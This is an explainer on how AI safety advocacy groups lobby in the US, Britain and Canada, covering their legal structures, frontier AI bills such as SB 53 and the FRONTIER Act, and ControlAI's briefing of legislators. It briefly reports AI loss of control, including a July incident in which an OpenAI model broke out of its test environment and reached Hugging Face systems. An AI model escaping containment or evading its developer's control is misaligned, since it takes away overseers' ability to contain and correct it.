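# How AI safety groups lobby for legislation, and what they must disclose

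## Who are the AI safety advocacy groups, and what counts as lobbying?

AI safety advocacy groups are non-profit organisations that advocate public policies to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They worry most about misuse, such as a terrorist using an AI model to help build a biological weapon, and about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' wishes and people can no longer stop them. Some groups want companies to report on their models and submit to outside tests. Others want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, because they think building it could lead to human extinction.

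AI safety advocacy groups do much of their work in the United States, Britain and Canada. None of these countries has a single law that sets binding duties for AI across sectors, as the European Union's AI Act does. The groups therefore try to persuade legislators to pass one, or at least to pass rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Of the seven groups described below, only the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, existed before 2020.

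### What the groups ask for

The closest to a common platform is a letter of 16 September 2026 to the leaders of the US Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models, and baseline federal rules that would not preempt (override) stricter state laws. They called these demands a minimum. Five of the seven groups below signed the letter; ControlAI and PauseAI, which want far more, did not.

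The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research charity, argues for its policies on national security grounds. It lists chip manufacturing, the security of computing power, malicious use and global cooperation as its priorities. It wants more federal investment in American chip plants because, according to its *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut the United States off from the foundries on which its AI industry depends. An industry lobbyist could support that position too, but the Action Fund also signed the September letter, which describes the most advanced systems as a "plausibly existential" risk.

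Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a broader agenda. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023, according to its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Its recommendations in *Our Priorities* include reporting requirements for the largest models, tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. ARI opposes preemption until strong federal guardrails are in place. It also wants faster permits for data centres, so it hardly counts as an opponent of AI development as such.

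Encode began as Encode Justice, a network of high school and college students that Sneha Revanur started when she was 15. An interview on Encode's website describes its early "AI 2030" agenda, which called on policymakers worldwide to protect young people's livelihoods and rights by 2030. The group has since put much of its effort into American state legislatures. In May 2026, Revanur said on a podcast that a state bill doesn't have to be transformative on its own, because each win raises the standard for the next (Qureshi, 2026). Encode's current federal demands are the ones in the September letter.

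The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is best known for its open letter of March 2023, which called on AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months and drew more than 30,000 signatures. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. FLI also signed the more modest Senate letter, which is consistent with its other positions because a group that wants a ban can still accept mandatory audits as a start.

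The Alliance for Secure AI has changed its approach the most in the shortest time. It launched in June 2025 as a charity to educate the public about advanced AI, "not to fear it or blindly champion it", in the words of *Shifting the Narrative*, a friendly profile in International Business Times. In September 2026 it asked the Senate only for standards, audits and a federal floor. Two months later it joined three other organisations in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a California judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

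PauseAI, a protest movement that started in the Dutch city of Utrecht in 2023, wants a treaty on AI. Its October 2024 proposal called for an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, that would have to approve large training runs (PauseAI, 2024). Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they could guarantee safety. A system would meet that threshold if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 computing operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Frontier models passed GPT-4 long ago, so the pause would restrict frontier developers immediately. Hundreds of people joined a march in London called by PauseAI's British branch in late November 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

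ControlAI asks for little besides a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. On its page about its American work, it rejects both data centre moratoriums and deregulation, arguing that neither addresses the risk of extinction. It operates in Britain as a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits there, and in the United States as a 501(c)(4), a tax status explained below. According to its *About Us* page, its staff have drafted bills for both countries.

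Legislators have taken up the idea of a superintelligence ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham the same month to back a ban proposed by their colleague Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach.

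### What lobbying means

Direct lobbying is communicating with legislators, their staff or officials to influence legislation or policy. The September letter is a clear example, since its signatories told senators what a bill should contain. In grassroots lobbying, a group urges members of the public to contact their legislators about legislation.

Lobbyists can also be either in-house, employed by the organisation they lobby for, or consultants, which are people or firms that a client pays to lobby. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reports lobbying in its own name, as an organisation with in-house lobbyists does. In a federal filing of October 2024, it reported lobbying expenses of $230,000 (ARI, 2024).

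The words a group uses to describe its work don't reliably show whether it lobbies. ARI says openly that it lobbies, while the CAIS Action Fund writes of convening, collaborating and educating policymakers, and ControlAI of informing them. A meeting with a senator's staff is direct lobbying if its purpose is to get a law passed, whatever the group calls it. The Action Fund's choice of executive director also suggests that it lobbies, since Varun Krovi was a chief of staff on Capitol Hill, according to CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team*.

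### Why one campaign has several legal bodies

A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code must limit its lobbying and stay out of election campaigns. In return, its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit for its purpose, but its donors get no deduction. It can also do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend on elections without that restriction. It can raise unlimited sums, as long as none of the money goes to a candidate's own campaign.

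| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | No | No |
| Lobbying | Within limits | No limit, if it serves the group's purpose | Not its function |
| Elections | No support for or opposition to candidates | Some, but not as the main activity | No spending limit, independently of candidates |
| Duty to name donors publicly | No | No | Yes |
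| Examples | Center for AI Safety, Center for Responsible Innovation | CAIS Action Fund, ARI | Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values |

A campaign that wants tax-deductible donations for research, freedom to lobby and a role in elections sets up more than one organization, because no single legal form offers all three. The Center for AI Safety has the usual pairing of a charity and a separate Action Fund. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the charity in 2022, and it does technical research, supports other researchers and publishes for the public. In May 2023 it released a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of professors and the heads of leading AI companies signed. Charities can easily do all of this within the rules. The Action Fund does the work that would count against a charity's lobbying limit, such as pressing senators on the contents of a bill.

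ARI has a similar sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), and has set out the terms of the relationship in unusual detail. CRI keeps to policy research, education and what it calls issue promotion, while ARI lobbies for specific proposals. According to Center for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*, the two are separate legal entities that may share resources under a formal agreement, and each spends donations only on its own activities. Their accounts are separate, but their work is less so, because CRI develops "politically feasible policy ideas" and educates policymakers about AI, which gives ARI's lobbyists a better-prepared audience. This is not improper, and companies and trade associations pay for research with the same hope, but readers of a CRI report should know that CRI is affiliated with a lobbying group.

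Carson's other ventures do the electoral work. In 2025 he and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. They also set up two super PACs, one for each party's candidates, to counter the committees that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Meta and others in the industry had founded, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Carson is also president of ARI, which is legally separate from these groups.

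### Four cases near the line

Whether an activity is lobbying depends on its audience, its content and sometimes who started the conversation. US tax rules for charities give the most detailed tests. Under them, a message to a legislator is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. "Specific legislation" includes numbered bills and definite proposals that nobody has introduced yet. A message to the public is grassroots lobbying if it meets the same two conditions and also calls on people to act.

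*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, is a research paper that describes ways AI could cause disaster and strategies to prevent it. A charity may go further and publish a report that supports or opposes a particular bill without lobbying, if the report lays out the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own view, is not sent only to people on one side, and does not directly urge anyone to contact a legislator. If the charity's staff later take the same report to a congressional office to win a vote, they may well be lobbying.

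A private briefing is harder to classify, because nobody outside the room hears what the group asked for. A briefing that only explained how companies train and test their models would be education. ControlAI openly goes further. In an account of its results, ControlAI (2026) says it tells lawmakers about the risks and the solutions and then asks them to act, "systematically and repeatedly". In the United States, the solution it proposes is a ban. On the ordinary definition this is direct lobbying, and since Sanders and Casar produced a bill, a request to support a ban can refer to specific legislation.

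When a group gives constituents an email tool, citizens send the messages, but the group supplies the means and usually the argument. ControlAI says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages urging elected officials to support legislation against superintelligence, which is grassroots lobbying in the everyday sense. The environmental organisation Food & Water Watch provides a clearer example, which meets every element of the tax test. In its petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it names the Sanders and Casar bill by number, supports it and asks readers to tell their members of Congress to pass it. An advertisement that only warned of the dangers of AI would be a public campaign and not lobbying, even if the sponsor hoped that legislators would see it.

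Testimony on invitation usually falls outside the definition of lobbying. A charity that answers a written request from a legislative committee is giving technical advice, and it may state an opinion on the bill at hand. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, testified in the Canadian Parliament at a series of hearings on AI risk, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI, and ControlAI credits its own work with bringing about those hearings. If so, lobbying helped produce the requests that the testimony answered. Written consultations are a simpler case. When the White House asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan, any company or citizen could respond. The CAIS Action Fund sent recommendations, which it announced in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*.

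Countries define lobbying differently, and the United States has two federal definitions. Its tax rules count a charity's appeals to the public as lobbying, while its lobbyist registration law deals with contact with officials and excludes such appeals. Britain's statutory register covers only consultant lobbyists, so a ControlAI employee who briefs a member of Parliament does not have to register. Canada's register also covers employees whose lobbying passes a set threshold, and those who register must declare appeals to the public as well. A group that uses the same email tool in two countries may therefore have to report it as lobbying in only one of them.

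## What AI law do the United States, Britain and Canada have, and what is missing?

As of December 2026, companies in all three countries must obey general laws on fraud, privacy, discrimination and product safety when they use AI. None has a national law specifying how frontier developers must test a model, whom they must inform when something goes wrong, or when they must hold a model back. A few American states have started to set such rules.

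The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the usual benchmark for a comprehensive AI law. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and phases in strict requirements over several years for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission supervises these providers and can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

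### What stands in for a federal statute in the United States

American agencies apply older statutes to AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its chatbot, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that use AI, and the Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips. Congress has also passed some narrow laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. But no federal statute requires a developer to check before releasing a model whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

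The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, does that kind of testing but relies on developers to agree to it. No statute establishes CAISI, so a later administration could close it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish it in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

President Donald Trump added a voluntary review with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing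 or preclearance, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so companies can legally decline to take part. PBS reported that Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Two months later, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards for judging them opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators are political opponents of the president, but they describe a real weakness of voluntary review. Without published criteria, neither a developer nor an outsider can tell whether officials have treated two models alike.

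In an earlier order, of December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, because a president's instructions to federal departments do not override state law the way an act of Congress or a regulation authorised by Congress does. The administration therefore has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The Justice Department has tried this in Colorado, where it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

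### The frontier laws of California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such an incident can happen if the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

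Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and how it protects model weights (a model's parameters). The state does not set the safety thresholds, so a developer with a cautious framework takes on stricter duties than one with a vague framework.

Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Because a company can run a powerful model for months before the public sees it, large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models. SB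 53 protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's. Some terms remain stricter than California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees them, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

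Both states require companies to disclose their safety practices and keep their own promises. Neither requires an outside audit or gives officials the power to approve a model before release.

### The 2026 proposals in the House

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that the draft's main duties borrow heavily from the state frontier laws. Its revenue threshold and incident-reporting deadlines are the same as California's.

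The main addition was a system of outside audits. CAISI would license private "independent verification organisations", and each large developer would have to hire one. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, these auditors would check whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The second check would close the gap in SB 53 that lets a company set itself a weak framework and comply by following it.

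In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the preempted laws would include the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI immediately opposed the preemption.

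The federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper. If Congress had failed to renew the law, the states would have regained their powers just as the federal duties ended. Developers would then have had to follow whatever laws the states still had.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three members from each party in all, introduced a shorter bill that contained only the rules for frontier models. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of the same framework. The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers:

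- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pass an annual compliance audit.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain a licensed auditor to assess their safety measures continuously.

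Because the bill counts spending, it would cover a laboratory that builds very powerful models before it earns much from them. Auditors could ask for access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report at least every six months, according to the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems. The standard the auditors would apply is much less precise than these rules. They would have to judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about that.

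The biggest change from the June draft is that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. The bill would bar other federal officials from restricting a frontier model on those grounds.

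| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from January 2027 | Discussion draft | Introduced, not passed |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $50 million and $1 billion in AI development spending |
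| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency orders to stop a model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

### The dispute over preemption

When Congress preempts state law, it can set a floor, which leaves states free to demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. The FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling by forbidding states to impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. It would preserve general laws, rules for users and laws that protect children. This is narrower than the June draft, which would preempt all state laws aimed at model development. For example, California's law on training data summaries would probably survive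 the FRONTIER Act, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

It is less clear how long the ceiling would last. The summary of the July bill from Trahan's office mentions no expiry date, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described a three-year preemption in September. The word "new" could also lead to litigation. Read literally, it would block only later laws and leave SB 53 in force, yet Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

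Supporters of a federal ceiling argue that developers need one standard because a company trains a model once and releases it in every state. That argument is strongest for duties such as incident reporting, where three different state deadlines add paperwork without necessarily improving safety. It is weaker when the federal rule requires little or nobody enforces it, because the ceiling would then also prevent states from fixing the problem. Earlier proposals would have blocked state laws without setting a federal safety standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans circulated preemption language again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

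### Why the Senate talks stalled

Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, led negotiations on the Senate's own bill. They considered a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They also considered letting the government block the release of certain unsafe models, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from Reuters, whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The senators had published no text, so the terms may have changed since.

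A company that published a weak framework and followed it would comply with California's SB 53, but it could still breach a duty of care to design for safety. The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks and opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak. The obstacle among Republicans was disagreement over whether to legislate at all. Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" in September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call. Republican senators who backed a bill would have spent scarce time before an election on something Trump might veto.

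By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The House bill moved no faster. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, had wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He was responding to a July incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

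### What the November election changed

Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees a chance of a federal standard. Trump can still veto bills, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the veto will push Congress towards light rules. The veto could just as easily lead to no law, if Democrats would rather wait for another president than accept a weak bill that preempts state laws.

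On 19 November, three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow.

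Congress had passed none of these frontier bills by early December. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Britain's postponed bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative programme, the Labour government repeated the aim but did not name a bill. Ministers then delayed the legislation and in 2025 discussed a broader bill that would also cover copyright, but it never reached Parliament.

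In the meantime, Britain has kept the approach that the previous Conservative government set out in 2023. Existing regulators apply general principles, such as safety and fairness, within their fields. For example, the data protection regulator covers personal data in AI systems, and the medicines regulator covers AI in medical devices. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, but no statute requires companies to submit models or act on the results.

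On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One argument for this order is that the leading developers are mostly American, so a British law alone might have little effect on how they train their models. But without waiting for other countries, Britain could require companies that sell there to report incidents, a duty that a statement of principles would not create.

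### Canada's lapsed act

Canada came closest to a comprehensive law. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results. For the worst offences, courts could have fined a company up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

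The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so legislators could not tell which companies it would cover. Critics also objected that the industry ministry, which promotes the sector, would oversee its regulation. In 2023 the government proposed extensive amendments, including duties for general-purpose systems. A House of Commons committee was still working through the bill when Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, which ended all unfinished government bills. Parliament never voted the bill down, and a government could introduce it again.

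Mark Carney's government has not done so. Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, put more weight on investment and adoption and began preparing a national strategy. Its public consultation covered research, business adoption, computing infrastructure, skills, and safety and public trust. The 2026 strategy can direct public money and set priorities for departments, but it can't fine a developer or compel one to report an incident. Canada still relies on its privacy, consumer and human rights laws, a voluntary 2023 code for generative AI, and a small AI safety institute that does research.

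### Many bills and no single regulator

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). They disagree about which department should be in charge. The FRONTIER Act would give oversight to the Commerce Department. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and one from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, as Roll Call reported.

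Each bill gives advocates another chance to influence the law. A group that fails to persuade one committee can take its proposal to another, or offer a definition or clause to a legislator who is still drafting a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee has been negotiating over frontier models while members of the Banking Committee pressed for a vote on chip exports to China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Industry lobbyists have the same opportunities, and their task is easier if they only want to prevent a law, since a bill that stalls in one committee may never reach a vote.

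Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed that the Senate have a single select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. In Britain and Canada, the government controls most of the legislative timetable, so advocates have fewer bills to amend than in the United States and must first convince ministers to introduce one.

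## How do the groups persuade legislators one at a time?

A small group without connections in government can still talk to ordinary legislators. ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has built its campaign around these legislators. Its staff contact them individually, brief them in private and ask each one to take a public position. ControlAI is the best case to study because it has published detailed accounts of how it does this. Most of the numbers below come from ControlAI or from people who work with it.

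### From a cold email to a signature

García Martínez (2025), the adviser who runs ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, gives the fullest description in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She says she first looked for members with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, and writing to everyone else worked better than she had expected. When members didn't reply, she wrote again, because an email often succeeds only if it is near the top of the inbox at the right moment. She says nobody got angry and some thanked her.

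The briefing takes about 45 minutes. García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause human extinction, since the listener will ask how, and a campaigner has little authority to answer. She instead shows the 2023 statement on extinction risk and points out signatories including the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She then explains what worries them. A model's abilities emerge from training on large amounts of data, rather than from engineers writing them line by line as they do with ordinary software, so even the developers understand little of what happens inside.

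She also brings press articles, which members often ask to keep, and a poll that ControlAI ran with the polling company YouGov. In the poll, 87 per cent of Britons supported making developers prove their systems are safe before release. Bridges, medicines and aircraft serve as examples of products that already have to pass such a test.

ControlAI then asks the legislator to sign a short statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. If the legislator signs, the group can show that name to the next one. The staff also use signatures to judge whether the briefing worked, since parliamentarians are usually too polite to say a meeting wasted their time. At the end, García Martínez asks which colleagues might be interested, and asks for an introduction if she has trouble reaching them.

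García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. About 42 per cent of the briefings were for members of the House of Commons, 35 per cent for members of the House of Lords, and 22 per cent for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

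She describes three stages of growth. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to go first, and several MPs and staffers had warned that no one would sign a text containing the word "extinction". Support then grew in line with the number of briefings until about 40 to 50 parliamentarians had signed. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. By February 2026 the campaign had more than 100 supporters.

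lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by two members of Torchbearer Community, gives a later count of 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. That means roughly 46 of the 650 MPs had signed, which is a lot for a team of about three advisers but far too few to carry a vote. Torchbearer Community is a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI, and some ControlAI staff helped found it, a conflict of interest that the assessment declares.

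Outsiders can check part of this account, because ControlAI publishes its supporters' names and anyone listed wrongly could object. But MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, so the number of briefings and the success rate come only from ControlAI. It reported that one in three of the legislators it briefed had signed by May 2025, and about one in two by early 2026. Both rates cover only legislators who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the emails. The rise may also be partly due to outside events. García Martínez herself mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

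### What supporters do next

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what he or she could do about the problem. She now brings up next steps earlier in the conversation. A British legislator without a government post can question ministers, ask for a debate or propose an amendment to a bill, and ControlAI advises on all of these.

The House of Lords held one such debate in January 2026, on an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt, the Labour peer who secured it, and another speaker thanked ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. Lord Tarassenko considered a moratorium unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Another peer feared that a one-sided halt would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on. The minister defended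 the government's policy of regulating most AI at the point of use, and declined to speculate about new legislation.

The campaign got a public answer to its question from a minister, though not the answer it wanted. Unlike a private briefing, the debate also gave peers who disagreed a chance to reply.

### Why small offices rely on outside briefings

According to García Martínez, an MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. These offices have nobody to read technical papers. A free briefing takes the place of that reading and lets the legislator ask basic questions in private.

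A legislator's office that has no time to research a subject also has no time to check what a campaigner says about it. The campaigner chooses the experts, the examples and the poll questions. García Martínez recommends simple, memorable points that a legislator can repeat to constituents, and warns against too much technical detail. This is good teaching advice, but the legislator may end up repeating an argument without knowing the main objections to it.

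Legislators may also pick up a campaign's wording. In the January debate, the second peer who thanked ControlAI said superintelligence was capable of "compromising our national security and upending international stability". Nearly the same words appeared two months later in an amendment that ControlAI had advised on.

One objection to this method is that a campaigner's briefing presents only one side. The talking points García Martínez lists all support the campaign. If a member suspects that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors, she replies that independent scientists share the concern and that some employees risked millions of dollars in equity to speak out. But her list doesn't include researchers who think superintelligence is a long way off. Lord Tarassenko named one of them, the AI scientist Yann LeCun, in the Lords.

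The campaigners reply that legislators already hear the other side. Several MPs and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks. The imbalance is greatest among ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI, in government disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates the imbalance, because ControlAI mainly lobbies backbenchers, whose meetings with companies nobody records. García Martínez adds that her team gives every party the same message and admits when a question is outside its expertise.

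These are good reasons for a legislator to accept the meeting, but they don't make the briefing balanced. Even an honest advocate decides what to leave out, and hearing from two lobbies doesn't replace hearing from someone without a position to defend. British legislators can get impartial briefings from the House of Commons Library and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, though neither will keep emailing members until they read one.

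### Amendment NC12, from draft to debate

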